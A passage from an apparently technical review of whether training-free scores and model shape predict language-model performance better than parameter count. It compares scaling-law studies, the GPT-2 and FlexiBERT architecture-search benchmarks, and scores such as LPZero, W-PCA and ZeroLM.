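The score looks at a network's memory before any training. A recurrent layer has to summarise everything it has read in its hidden state, a vector that it updates with each token. If an untrained layer gives very similar hidden states to different texts, training may have trouble telling those texts apart. The score works as follows:

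1. Feed a small batch of texts through the untrained network and record the hidden state that one layer produces for each.
2. Calculate the correlation between the hidden states for every pair of texts, and arrange the results in a matrix.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ of the matrix. For N texts there are N of them, and they always add up to N. They are all 1 if the hidden states are unrelated, and a few are large and the rest near zero if the states are similar.
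4. Combine the eigenvalues:

S = −Σ (ln(λ + k) + 1/(λ + k))

where k is 0.00001 and prevents division by zero. The expression in brackets is smallest when λ is 1, so the score is highest for unrelated hidden states.

With two texts whose hidden states have a correlation of c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c:

| Correlation between the two hidden states | Eigenvalues | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
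| 0 | 1 and 1 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | −2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | −8.9 |

The score barely changes between unrelated and moderately similar states, but it drops sharply when states are nearly identical. It may therefore be more useful for rejecting bad cells than for choosing between good ones. A tau computed over all 8,795 networks doesn't measure those two uses separately.

The score correlated substantially with loss only when it was computed on the first or second of the three layers.

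Hidden covariance's tau of 0.37 is more impressive here than it would be on the transformer benchmarks, because a score that only tracked parameter count would have a tau near zero on these networks. Hidden covariance must therefore measure something that parameter count misses. But it is still a weak predictor. It was also designed for recurrent networks, and its success doesn't show that a similar score would add anything to parameter count for transformers.

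### Are transformer search spaces too uniform?

Parameter count was the main predictor of performance among Serianni and Kalita's transformers, but not among their recurrent networks. They think this is because transformer searches keep the sequence of parts fixed, and they expect it to continue until those searches also let the connections vary.

In the formula, this means that σ, the scatter at a given size, should be larger for freely wired search spaces than for uniform ones. A lower correlation alone isn't enough to confirm this, because the correlation also falls when the models are closer in size, as the recurrent networks probably were.

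Yang and colleagues' comparison of image networks offers some indirect support, since parameter count ranked networks best where only layer widths varied. The GPT-2 benchmark also fits, because its candidates differ almost only in their dimensions and parameter count ranks them extremely well. The FlexiBERT models fit less well, because parameter count ranked them much less reliably even though they share the standard sequence of parts.

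A direct test would need trained transformers with varied connections and a wide range of sizes, and it would need a very large number of them because there are so many possible ways to connect a transformer. Serianni and Kalita named three searches that had allowed this kind of variation (The Evolved Transformer, Primer and AutoBERT-Zero), but no benchmark of trained models existed for any of them.

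Later searches have added more kinds of parts but still restrict how those parts connect. Woehrle and colleagues point out that even recent searches over mixtures of attention, convolution and recurrence choose among ready-made blocks. The seven architectures from Fu and colleagues are the nearest thing to a test in such a space, and the rank correlation (rho) between their size and performance was only 0.54. But the largest was only 1.5 times the size of the smallest, so the low correlation may come from the narrow range of sizes rather than from the different types of blocks.

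Free wiring is harder for language models than for image networks because a random combination of operations can let a model use information from later tokens. Ordinary attention blocks prevent this with a built-in mask, which a randomly wired network lacks. Woehrle and colleagues solved this by tracking which values contain information about later tokens as the search assembles a network. Each operation then masks those values differently. For example, a linear layer treats them as zero, while a softmax treats them as minus infinity. The search never picks an operation that would leak this information.

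Their search, which starts from random networks, found models that were competitive with hand-designed ones on small language datasets. The hand-designed models had 10 million to 20 million parameters, and the models from the search had to be smaller. So better wiring can sometimes make up for fewer parameters. But these models were the best of many candidates, and the hypothesis is about how well size ranks all of them. Training a random sample of models from this search space and comparing their losses with their sizes would test the hypothesis directly.

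### Why the two transformer benchmarks disagree

Parameter count has a tau of 0.847 on the GPT-2 benchmark and only 0.44 on the FlexiBERT benchmark. With hundreds of models in each, chance can't explain a gap that large. But the benchmarks differ in many ways at once:

| | GPT-2 benchmark | FlexiBERT benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 2 to 16 | 2 or 4 |
| Width | 128 to 1,024 | 128 or 256 |
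| How tokens exchange information | Attention only | Attention, a fixed transform or convolution |
| Target | Perplexity | Average score on GLUE tasks |
| Pretraining | Full | A tenth of the usual steps |
| Parameters counted | Non-embedding | All trainable parameters |
| Tau | 0.847 | 0.44 |

The sizes in FlexiBERT are much closer together. Nearly all of its architectures have four layers, and going from a width of 128 to 256 makes each layer two to four times as large. With the feed-forward options included, the spread of ln N for the layers is roughly 0.5, about half that of the GPT-2 benchmark. If nothing else changed, halving the spread would lower the correlation from 0.97 to 0.88. For normally distributed values, tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r), so this corresponds to a tau of 0.69. Even if only width varied, with a spread of at least 0.35, tau would be about 0.59. The narrower range could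 therefore account for roughly half of the drop, but probably not all of it.

The metric being predicted could explain much of the remaining difference. Size can rank BERT-type models well, since Javaheripi and colleagues got a rho of 0.96 to 0.98 for 300 of them when they used perplexity. GLUE scores measure the results of pretraining less directly because they also depend on each model's single round of further training.

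Other experiments also suggest that task results are less regular than loss. van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of identical models trained with different seeds. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored only about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. Their overall accuracy was much more stable, because averaging over many questions removes a lot of this variation. On several harder tasks, however, models of every size did about as well as guessing. Klyuchnikov and colleagues found no relationship between perplexity and GLUE score among the recurrent networks trained on the Penn Treebank, so even a perfect ranking by perplexity would not have helped predict GLUE scores. They attribute this to the small vocabulary.

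Shorter pretraining may also have weakened the effect of size. In the law fitted by Ajroldi and colleagues, b is lower when there is less training text, and larger models would gain the most from further training. But the law was fitted to models that predict the next token, all of them much larger than the FlexiBERT models, so it is unclear how large the effect is here.

The choice of operations adds scatter that the GPT-2 benchmark doesn't have. Self-attention uses four trained matrices, while a fixed Fourier transform mixes information between tokens without any trained weights. Replacing the Fourier transform with self-attention adds parameters and also changes how the model processes text, so there is no reason to expect the same effect on GLUE as from adding that many parameters to the feed-forward part. Choosing between operations is a mild version of the free wiring that Serianni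 and Kalita recommend, and by their argument it should make size a worse predictor.

The comparison also depends on which parameters are counted. On the GPT-2 benchmark, total parameter count has a tau of only 0.582. If the FlexiBERT count includes embeddings, as a count of trainable parameters normally does, 0.582 is in one sense the fairer figure to compare it with, and the gap shrinks to 0.14. But the embedding table probably distorts the count less in FlexiBERT. In the GPT-2 search space, the table's size can change while the layers stay the same, whereas in FlexiBERT it either stays fixed or grows with the width of the layers, so it rarely makes a model with small layers look large.

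The same gap appears for attention confidence. Without correction for size, its tau was 0.49 on FlexiBERT, while Dong and colleagues report 0.676 on the GPT-2 benchmark. This suggests that the GPT-2 models are easier to rank, at least with scores that increase with network size.

Researchers could separate some of these causes without pretraining any new models. They could measure the effect of range by recomputing tau on GPT-2 models whose sizes vary as little as FlexiBERT's. They could isolate the effect of the target by using pretraining loss instead of GLUE scores to rank the 500 FlexiBERT models. Comparing only models that use the same operations would show how much differences in operations contribute.

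## How much does architecture matter once parameter count is fixed?

Parameter count can't distinguish between models of equal size, so a predictor that ranks them correctly adds information. How much it can improve on parameter count depends on how much the models' losses differ. Kaplan et al. varied model shape at a fixed parameter count and found that losses differed by at most a few percent. Javaheripi et al. found much the same when they varied the aspect ratio of small models. Newer studies have tested more shapes at larger sizes and disagree about which are best.

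### What is a loss gap worth?

Closing a small gap in loss takes a much larger percentage increase in parameters. If loss falls as N^−b, where N is the parameter count, lowering it by a fraction g takes (1 − g)^(−1/b) times as many parameters. With the 2020 exponent of 0.076, closing a 1 percent gap takes 0.99^(−1/0.076) = 1.14 times as many, or 14 percent more.

The exchange rate depends on b. The table also uses the lowest and highest slopes from the law that Ajroldi's team fitted, which describe a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 6 billion tokens and one with 100 million trained on 200 billion:

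| Reduction in loss | Extra parameters, b = 0.076 | b = 0.040 | b = 0.104 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 percent | 14 percent | 29 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 percent | 30 percent | 66 percent | 21 percent |
| 5 percent | 96 percent | 261 percent | 64 percent |

A better shape is worth most for a large model with little training text, because extra parameters help that model least. The conversions below use 0.076 unless otherwise noted.

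### The conditional scaling law

*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test of shape at a fixed size. They trained more than 200 transformers, most with 80 million, 145 million or 297 million non-embedding parameters and some with 1 billion or 3 billion. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, except the 3-billion models, which got 100 billion tokens.

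Bian's team kept the number of layers the same within each size, because changing it strongly affects both speed and accuracy. They varied the width and the ratio *r* of feed-forward parameters to attention parameters. With N and the number of layers fixed, a wider model has to save parameters elsewhere, as three of their 80-million models show:

| Width | Attention heads | Feed-forward width | Width / √N | r |
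| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 384 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.043 | 2.4 |
| 768 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.086 | 2.4 |
| 1,536 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.171 | 2.4 |

Dividing the width by √N makes it possible to compare models of different sizes. Loss plotted against this ratio forms a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point in nearly the same place for all three small sizes. The curve for *r* is also U-shaped, so a model can have too much attention as well as too little.

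The conditional scaling law describes both curves. Writing x for width / √N,

L = (a₀ + a₁ ln x + a₂/x) × (b₀ + b₁ ln r + b₂/r) × L_opt(N, D)

L_opt is the lowest loss that any shape reaches with N parameters and D tokens, and the two brackets describe how far a particular shape falls short of it. In each bracket, one term rises slowly and the other falls quickly, which produces a U-shaped curve. The minima are at x = a₂/a₁ and r = b₂/b₁. A version that adds the shape effects to L_opt instead of multiplying by them fits about equally well.

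If all the candidates have the same N and D, they also have the same L_opt, so it can't affect their order. A designer who only wants to rank them therefore needs just the two brackets.

When Bian and colleagues fitted the law to their three small sizes, the best values came out at x = 0.08 and r = 1.03. That is roughly one feed-forward parameter for every attention parameter. A standard GPT-style layer has two, and Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B has 4.8. The fitted constants also give the cost of missing the best values:

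| Shape | Increase in loss | Extra parameters to make up for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the best width | 1.2 percent | 17 percent |
| Twice the best width | 0.7 percent | 10 percent |
| r = 0.5 | 0.5 percent | 7 percent |
| r = 4.8 | 1.2 percent | 17 percent |

The worst combinations within the range of the fit are about 3.5 percent above the best, so the law is consistent with the older finding of a few percent. But that gap applies to fairly extreme shapes, such as a 145-million-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and only four attention heads.

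### Did the small models predict the large ones?

Bian's team used the law fitted to the three small sizes to predict the losses of their 1-billion-parameter variants, which parameter count can't rank. They report a high correlation (rho) between the predicted and actual losses. They also used the law to choose the shape of a model they trained and called Panda-1B, which had the lowest loss of all the variants at that size.

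The law was less accurate about how much the shape would help. Its constants imply that the LLaMA-3.2-1B shape would have a loss 1.3 percent higher than Panda-1B's, but the measured gap was 0.75 percent.

The choice of models used to fit the law also matters. Including models with *r* below 0.5 or above 5 clearly lowered rho at 1 billion parameters. Fitting the law only to the 1-billion variants gave a better ranking of the 3-billion candidates than fitting it to all four smaller sizes, and led to a slightly different shape with a loss of 2.606 instead of 2.619. Bian and colleagues conclude that models about a third of the target size may be enough, and sometimes preferable.

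The refitted constants make the U-shaped curve for width much steeper. Halving the best width would raise the loss by 3.8 percent instead of 1.2 percent. This is an extrapolation, because the 1-billion variants covered only values of x from 0.066 to 0.091, but it means the effect of a badly chosen width at larger sizes is still uncertain.

The law couldn't account for group size in grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Loss rose and fell with no smooth pattern as the group size changed, so the team tries the possible sizes one at a time.

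### The gains over LLaMA-3.2

The paper's headline result is up to 2.1 percent higher accuracy and 42 percent higher throughput (tokens generated per second) than LLaMA-3.2. These gains come from different models. The Panda models have the shapes with the lowest predicted loss. The Surefire models are the fastest that the team found while requiring the loss to stay at about LLaMA's level:

| Model | Loss | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Tokens per second |
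| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2.803 | 54.9 | 9,306 |
| Panda-1B | 2.782 | 57.0 | 6,218 |
| Surefire-1B | 2.804 | 55.4 | 11,283 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2.625 | 61.9 | 4,311 |
| Panda-3B | 2.619 | 62.5 | 3,335 |
| Surefire-3B | 2.620 | 62.6 | 4,842 |

(The speeds are for an H200 graphics processor handling 128 requests at once.)

Panda-1B has a lead of 2.1 percentage points, but it runs a third slower than the LLaMA model. Surefire-3B had a 42 percent advantage on an older A100 processor with 64 requests at once. With 16 requests, its advantage was 11 percent on the A100 and only 2 percent on the H200.

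With the 2020 exponent, Panda-1B's lower loss is equivalent to having about 10 percent more parameters. The LLaMA rows give a separate estimate of the exponent. Going from 0.97 billion to 2.82 billion non-embedding parameters lowered the loss from 2.803 to 2.625, so b = 0.062 and the equivalent increase is 13 percent. The better shape therefore lowered the loss about as much as adding 100 million to 125 million parameters would.

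Panda-3B's advantage is 0.2 percent, equivalent to having 3 percent more parameters. Results varied by about as much between seeds in some recent experiments, so this advantage could be chance. The refitted 3-billion-parameter shape gained 0.7 percent.

The LLaMA models in this comparison have Meta's shapes, but Bian's team trained them from scratch on 100 billion tokens, which makes the comparison between shapes fair. On Wikipedia text, the perplexity per byte was 1.715 for the retrained LLaMA-3.2-1B, 1.702 for Panda-1B and 1.581 for the model that Meta released. Meta's training therefore reduced the loss about ten times as much as Panda-1B's shape did.

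### Why might loss fall in proportion to depth?

Bian and colleagues left depth out. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, include it, using a version of Liu and Gore's formula that doesn't fix the exponents in advance:

L = c_w / width^p + c_d / layers^q + c_D / D^s + L₀

They fitted this to about 200 of the training runs by Hoffmann's team, using the losses that Besiroglu's team recovered. The exponents were p = 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and q = 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, and the average error was 0.4 percent. Both exponents are close to 1, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

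Their explanation is that most layers do similar work. They measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M rotates the vector for a token. The first and last layers rotate it a lot. The middle layers each make a small change of similar size for 99.6 percent of tokens, and those changes get smaller in deeper models. If each layer approximates the same correction with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and their average over ℓ layers shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

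Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a fixed 128-layer network. The imitators' loss fell as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is their number of layers, when each layer of the fixed network had its own random weights. The loss eventually fell as 1/ℓ³ when all the fixed network's layers shared the same weights, which made the vector passed between layers follow a smooth path. Real language models look more like the first case, although the researchers say they can't rule out another mechanism that would produce the same pattern.

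If both exponents are exactly 1, the best width and depth grow in proportion. Liu and Gore use this result to derive a best width-to-depth ratio of about 64. The loss looks less flat between their ratios of 20 and 180 when differences are measured by the extra parameters needed to offset them. By their formula, the width and depth terms add up to 14 percent more at either end of that range than at their minimum. That minimum falls only as N^(−1/3), so making up the difference takes about 48 percent more parameters (1.14³ ≈ 1.48).

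### Should depth or width grow faster?

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 shapes at 12 sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. Their models read single bytes instead of word fragments, so the vocabulary has 256 entries and the embeddings hardly affect the parameter count. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. In a curve fitted to all the results, depth grows as N^0.46 and width as N^0.27.

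Loss was much more sensitive to too few layers than to too many. At 50 million parameters, every depth from 12 to 64 layers came within about 1 percent of the best loss. The 8-layer model was 1.8 percent worse and would need 27 percent more parameters to make up the difference. The 4-layer model was nearly 5 percent worse, and the single-layer model almost 30 percent.

Sun's team connect shape to what they call gradient superposition. They measure how strongly a trained model's output responds to small changes in its input, and how much the responses to different inputs overlap. In simple regression, fitting noise increases both this measure and the prediction error, so they suspect that poorly shaped transformers also amplify errors. Across shapes, the measure's correlation with loss was at least 0.95 at each size from 10 million parameters up, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6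 million. The measure can't be used to choose a shape in advance because it requires a trained model, and the correlation doesn't show that amplified errors cause the higher loss.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reach the opposite conclusion about growth. They trained 30 transformers with 27 million to about 7 billion total parameters and argue that width should grow 2.8 times as fast as depth. Their results at about 1.1 billion parameters are:

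| Layers | Width | Total parameters | Loss | Extra parameters to match the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2,560 | 1,206 million | 2.847 | 13 percent |
| 24 | 1,792 | 1,109 million | 2.821 | none |
| 48 | 1,280 | 1,075 million | 2.839 | 9 percent |
| 64 | 1,152 | 1,138 million | 2.897 | 42 percent |
| 80 | 1,024 | 1,112 million | 2.978 | 104 percent |

From 12 to 48 layers, the loss varies by less than 1 percent. The 80-layer model is 5.6 percent worse than the best, so it would need about twice as many parameters to catch up. At 3 billion, 72 layers did 6.4 percent worse than 40. At 7 billion, 64 layers did 5.2 percent worse than 32, although the deep model also had 7 percent fewer parameters. (The paper gives its size as 6.38 billion in some places and 7.08 billion in another. The stated width and depth imply 6.38 billion.)

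Fahim and Karim blame weak gradients in the early layers of deep models. They found that gradients shrank towards the early layers, more gradually in wider models, but they measured this after 1,000 steps, when the learning rate was still warming up. Their optimizer, AdamW, also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a weak gradient doesn't necessarily mean slow learning.

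The evidence that very deep, narrow models did worse in these experiments is fairly strong, but the rule about growth is not well supported. Fahim and Karim derive it by minimising a loss formula with the depth penalty set to zero. That formula depends only on layers × width², so it gives the same loss however a given total is divided between depth and width, and minimising it can't show which division is best. Their measurements also contradict the rule, since depth grew by 67 percent and width by only 36 percent between the best models at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

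Here is what each growth rule implies for a model with ten times as many parameters:

| Source | Layers | Width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, with both exponents equal to 1 | 2.2 times as many | 2.2 times as wide |
| Sun and colleagues | 2.9 times as many | 1.9 times as wide |
| Fahim and Karim | 1.4 times as many | 2.7 times as wide |

Uncertainty in the fit by Liu and colleagues is too small to explain the disagreement over how fast the best depth grows with parameter count N. Their fit has separate width and depth terms, with exponents p and q, so the best depth grows as N^(p/(2q + p)). Varying q within its error range gives growth exponents from 0.25 to 0.35, compared with 0.46 for Sun's team and about 0.15 for Fahim and Karim.

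A ratio of 64 predicts the depths of Fahim and Karim's best models fairly well at two sizes. It gives about 27 layers at 1 billion parameters and 39 at 3 billion, and the best depths they found were 24 and 40. It fails at 7 billion, where it points slightly towards the 64-layer model, which performed worse. It also fails for Sun's 50-million-parameter models, where it gives 10 layers instead of 40. Extending Sun's curve to 1 billion parameters would give about 126 layers, far beyond the depth at which Fahim and Karim's models got much worse. Sun and colleagues don't recommend extending the curve this way, and their models had unusually small attention heads, with only four dimensions each.

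### How training settings affect the comparison

Some of the disagreement may come from training. Fahim and Karim used one learning rate and one seed for all 30 models, and Sun's team used the same base learning rate at every depth. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate fell by half as models grew from 8 to 24 layers, with width growing in step. Setting the rate too high raised the loss by 0.023 at 8 layers and by 0.098 at 20. The increase at 20 layers is more than half the gap between Fahim and Karim's 24-layer and 80-layer models. The 2026 study used a different optimizer, though, so it doesn't show that Fahim and Karim's learning rate was too high for their deep models. If the rate was too low for their shallow models, tuning would widen the gap.

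Comparisons of model shape also depend on how researchers match sizes. *DepthBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing shapes, points out that matching total parameter counts favours deep models, which are narrower and so have smaller embeddings and more parameters in their layers. Fahim and Karim matched total counts approximately, and their 80-layer model had about 9 percent more parameters in its layers than their 24-layer one. The 80-layer model still performed worse, so correcting for the embeddings would strengthen their case against very deep models.

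The best depth also depends on how the layers connect. In a standard transformer, a residual connection adds each layer's output to the vector passing through the network. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares a modified design, LDM, with the standard one on DepthBench's shapes. LDM had lower perplexity than the standard design at every ratio of width to depth, at both 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Its perplexity was lowest at moderate ratios at the smaller size, but kept falling as the model got deeper at the larger size. A rival design, HC, did slightly better than LDM in the deepest 400-million-parameter model but stopped improving with depth at 1.6 billion. A rule for the best shape may therefore fail when another part of the architecture changes.

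Some comparisons that seem to favour depth really measure size. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), adding six layers to a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 lowered the loss more per added parameter than widening it to 1,152. With standard layers, the extra depth adds about 42 million parameters and the extra width about 106 million. Because returns diminish as models grow, the 2020 law predicts that the smaller addition would lower the loss about 27 percent more per parameter even if shape had no effect. The paper warns against concluding that depth is generally better.

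### How much can a predictor gain?

How much shape matters depends on which shapes a designer is considering. Among sensible shapes, performance usually differs by around 1 percent. Parameter count doesn't capture this difference, which is equivalent to adding perhaps 10 to 30 percent more parameters. That is small compared with the range of sizes in a typical search, but it matters to a designer with a fixed memory budget. The gap between a sensible shape and an extreme one can be equivalent to doubling the parameter count.

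Designers can get much of that larger gain without a sophisticated predictor. For example, the ratio of width to depth is enough to rule out an 80-layer model with a width of 1,024. For candidates of equal size, a simple shape rule would be a fairer baseline than parameter count. The rule could measure how far each candidate is from 64 units of width per layer and from equal numbers of feed-forward and attention parameters. A predictor that only rejects extreme shapes might do no better than this rule.

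### Can shape affect tasks more than loss?

Pretraining loss may understate the importance of a model's shape. In *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Yi Tay and colleagues found that shape could affect performance after fine-tuning even when it made little difference to pretraining loss. Deeper, narrower models tended to transfer better.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes small models from the Chinese video company Bilibili, reports a similar result. The team compared a 36-layer model with a 9-layer one, giving each 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters and the same amount of computation. The deeper model was consistently better, and the team chose 36 layers for the released model. But a 9-layer model of that size is very shallow. By the 12 × layers × width² formula, it would be about 3,050 wide, a width-to-depth ratio of roughly 340, so Liu and Gore's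 formula would also predict a noticeably higher loss. The result supports avoiding very shallow models more than it shows that task performance diverges from loss.

The results from Bian and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because Surefire-1B and the retrained LLaMA-3.2-1B have almost exactly the same loss. Surefire-1B's average accuracy is half a point higher. Nearly all of that difference comes from one task, CoQA, in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. Surefire-1B scored 52.7 on it and the LLaMA model scored 48.7. On the other eight tasks, their averages differ by about 0.01 points.

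A four-point difference at equal loss could be a real effect of shape on one skill, but it could also be chance, because only one model of each shape was trained. At 3 billion parameters, the refitted shape had a lower loss than Panda-3B, 2.606 against 2.619, but both averaged 62.5 on the tasks. Using the conditional law to choose between those two would have lowered the loss without improving average accuracy.

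## Have newer training-free scores beaten parameter count?

At least three recent training-free scores rank small transformers better than parameter count does on a standard benchmark. But their leads are small, and one lead seems to disappear when the input text changes. Few of the tests compare models of equal size, which is where a designer most needs help.

### LPZero evolves a formula

Researchers invented most earlier scores by hand. Dong and colleagues had a program search for one instead, by a process modelled on natural selection. Each candidate formula takes two of six quantities from a network: its weights, activations, gradients, input gradients, attention heads and softmax outputs. It transforms each with simple operations such as a logarithm, a square or an average, then adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides the two results. The search, called LPZero, works as follows:

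1. Create 80 random formulas.
2. Score 50 architectures with each formula, and measure its rho with their known results.
3. Pick two parents from the best 10 percent of the formulas.
4. Combine parts of the parents and make random changes, each with a probability of one half.
5. Discard the new formula if it breaks a rule, for example by taking the logarithm of a negative number.
6. Otherwise test it on 50 architectures, and keep the best 80 formulas found so far.
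7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 up to 1,000 times.

The whole search takes about 10 hours of graphics-processor time. The paper puts the number of possible formulas at 24,000, from 15 pairs of quantities, 20 operations for each member of the pair and 4 ways to combine them. (The formula it found for FlexiBERT applies two operations to each quantity, which would allow about 9.6 million.)

The winning formula for FlexiBERT was

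S = Σ [(1/H)² + ln softmax(‖A‖)]

where H comes from the attention heads and ‖A‖ is the overall size of a block's activations. Dong and colleagues interpret the two terms as rewarding efficient heads and balanced activations. It's hard to see why that would predict language understanding. Taken literally, the second term does nothing, because the softmax of a single number is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. It can matter only if the softmax compares several blocks.

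For the GPT-2 benchmark, the search produced an unrelated formula based on gradients and average weights.

### W-PCA multiplies size by a second count

Wang (2025), in *W-PCA Based Gradient-Free Proxy for Efficient Search of Lightweight Language Models*, multiplies parameter count by a factor derived from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which data vary most and how much of the variance each direction covers.

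Wang passes a batch of text through the untrained network and records the values just after the first feed-forward matrix in each layer. A layer's score is the number of directions needed to cover a chosen share of the variance. For example, if the chosen share is 90 percent and five directions have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three are enough, so the layer scores 3. W-PCA adds up the layer scores and multiplies the total by the parameter count.

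The idea came from watching two BERT-type models train. Their component counts rose along with their GLUE scores, and layers that started with high counts tended to keep them. Two models are weak evidence, but the score did fairly well on FlexiBERT, where parameter count had a tau of 0.429, the component count alone had 0.466, and their product had 0.526. These component counts are the number of components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance. Raising that threshold to 99.9 percent lowered the product's tau to 0.499.

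The paper's conclusion advertises a lead of 0.220, but that is over a hand-designed attention score. Over parameter count, the lead is 0.097.

Some of that lead may come from model size. The component count is a sum over layers, and no layer can have more components than the model's width. Wang also reports a strong rank correlation between the component count and parameter count.

### ZeroLM is nearly another parameter count

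Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroLM*, use no text at all. For a weight matrix with *n* rows and *m* columns, they calculate

S(W) = (sum of the squared weights) / min(n, m)

They add up these values separately for the attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices, then combine the two sums:

Score = Σ over layers of [α × attention + (1 − α) × feed-forward]

To choose α, they try 31 values from −1.5 to 1.5 on a sample of models with known results and average the two best values. They also give a rule for estimating α without any trained models.

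This looks like a measurement of the weights, but in an untrained network the weights are random numbers. Suppose they all have the same standard deviation *s*. The squared weights then add up to about *n* × *m* × *s*², and dividing by the shorter side leaves *s*² times the longer side. Each attention matrix therefore contributes *s*² × width, and each feed-forward matrix contributes *s*² × feed-forward width. With α at 0.5, a standard layer scores

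s² × (2 × width + feed-forward width)

The same layer has 2 × width × (2 × width + feed-forward width) parameters, so the score is the parameter count divided by twice the width, times a constant. For a width of 512, a feed-forward width of 2,048 and an *s* of 0.02, the score is 1.23 whether calculated directly or from the parameter count.

ZeroLM is therefore close to a parameter count that gives less credit for width. Changing α shifts the balance between attention and feed-forward layers, and initializing the weights differently changes the formula, but the score still depends almost entirely on the model's dimensions. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that changing the random seed hardly affects the score. If ZeroLM ranks models better than parameter count does, perhaps designers should count parameters differently, which they could do without building the network.

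### The published results

The figures in this table are tau. W-PCA's comes from its own paper, where parameter count had a tau of 0.429 instead of 0.454:

| Method | FlexiBERT (500 models) | GPT-2 benchmark (200 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter count | 0.454 | 0.582 |
| Non-embedding parameter count | not reported | 0.847 |
| Attention confidence | 0.475 | 0.676 |
| LPZero | 0.511 | 0.886 |
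| W-PCA | 0.526 | not reported |
| ZeroLM | 0.532 | 0.871 |

ZeroLM ranks 76.6 percent of model pairs correctly on FlexiBERT, compared with 72.7 percent for parameter count. On the GPT-2 benchmark, LPZero ranks 94.3 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 92.4 percent for non-embedding parameter count.

The parameter-count baseline itself varies between papers. On FlexiBERT, its rho is 0.546 in Wang's paper, 0.590 in Dong's and 0.652 in Chen's. Counting parameters involves no randomness, so the papers must differ in which parameters they count, which models they use or how they calculate rho. The figures differ by up to 0.106, so a newer score's lead over parameter count can depend heavily on which paper's baseline is used.

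Parameter count did slightly better than a newer score in a much larger test. *NEAR* proposes a score that, like W-PCA, estimates how many independent directions a layer's values use. On 20,000 GPT-style architectures from the smallest search space in HW-GPT-Bench, this score had a tau of 0.90, while parameter count had 0.92. The same paper reports a tau of only 0.68 for MeCo, another recent score that does very well on some image networks.

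### Changing the input text

A useful score shouldn't depend much on which text the untrained network receives. Dong's team used OpenWebText for FlexiBERT. Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with text from WikiText-103, and got very different values of tau for some of them:

| Score | OpenWebText | WikiText-103 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LPZero | 0.511 | 0.126 |
| Activation distance | 0.081 | 0.518 |
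| Head importance | 0.050 | 0.221 |
| Synflow | 0.322 | −0.320 |
| Fisher | 0.139 | −0.148 |
| SNIP | 0.119 | −0.112 |
| Attention confidence | 0.475 | 0.473 |
| EZNAS | 0.483 | 0.479 |
| Parameter count | 0.454 | 0.454 |

With the new text, LPZero goes from predicting performance much better than parameter count to much worse, while activation distance goes from almost useless to better than parameter count.

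The text may not be the whole explanation, though. The first column comes from Dong and colleagues and the second from new calculations by Chen's team, so the code may differ too. The sign reversals in particular look like a difference in reporting, perhaps because one of the papers dropped the minus signs. Synflow, Fisher and SNIP all change sign but keep almost the same magnitude, which would be a strange effect of changing the text. Standard Synflow doesn't use data at all, but Chen's team lists it among the scores that do, so their version may be different.

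A dropped sign can't explain the results for LPZero and activation distance. The activation distance results may differ because only one team corrected the score for network size. LPZero's drop is more worrying because its developers chose the formula using OpenWebText, so the formula may be fitted to that text. Random starting weights probably didn't cause the drop, since Chen's team found LPZero stable when they changed the seed.

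### Two papers disagree about the same models

The GPT-2 benchmark allows a cleaner comparison. Both teams used the same 200 models, text from WikiText-103 and batches of 16. Many of their results agree to within 0.001, but others are far apart:

| Score | Tau in Dong and colleagues | Tau in Chen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention confidence | 0.676 | 0.677 |
| Activation distance | 0.644 | 0.644 |
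| Head importance | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| SNIP | 0.858 | 0.506 |
| Gradient norm | 0.834 | 0.493 |
| GraSP | 0.765 | −0.380 |
| Jacobian cosine | 0.227 | 0.532 |

(A positive tau here means that the score favours models with lower perplexity.)

SNIP beats non-embedding parameter count in the first paper but does worse than even total parameter count in the second. The choice of text can't explain the difference this time, so the two teams must have calculated SNIP differently.

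One possible difference between the two papers is whether they include the embedding table when calculating SNIP and gradient norm. Both scores combine values from individual weights, so they should behave somewhat like total parameter count (tau of 0.582) if embeddings are included, and more like non-embedding parameter count (tau of 0.847) if they are not. The two sets of results roughly match this pattern, although neither paper tests the explanation.

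A tau a few hundredths higher than parameter count's in one paper is weak evidence that a score is the better predictor, because a change in the code can move tau by ten times as much.

### Tuning on the benchmark

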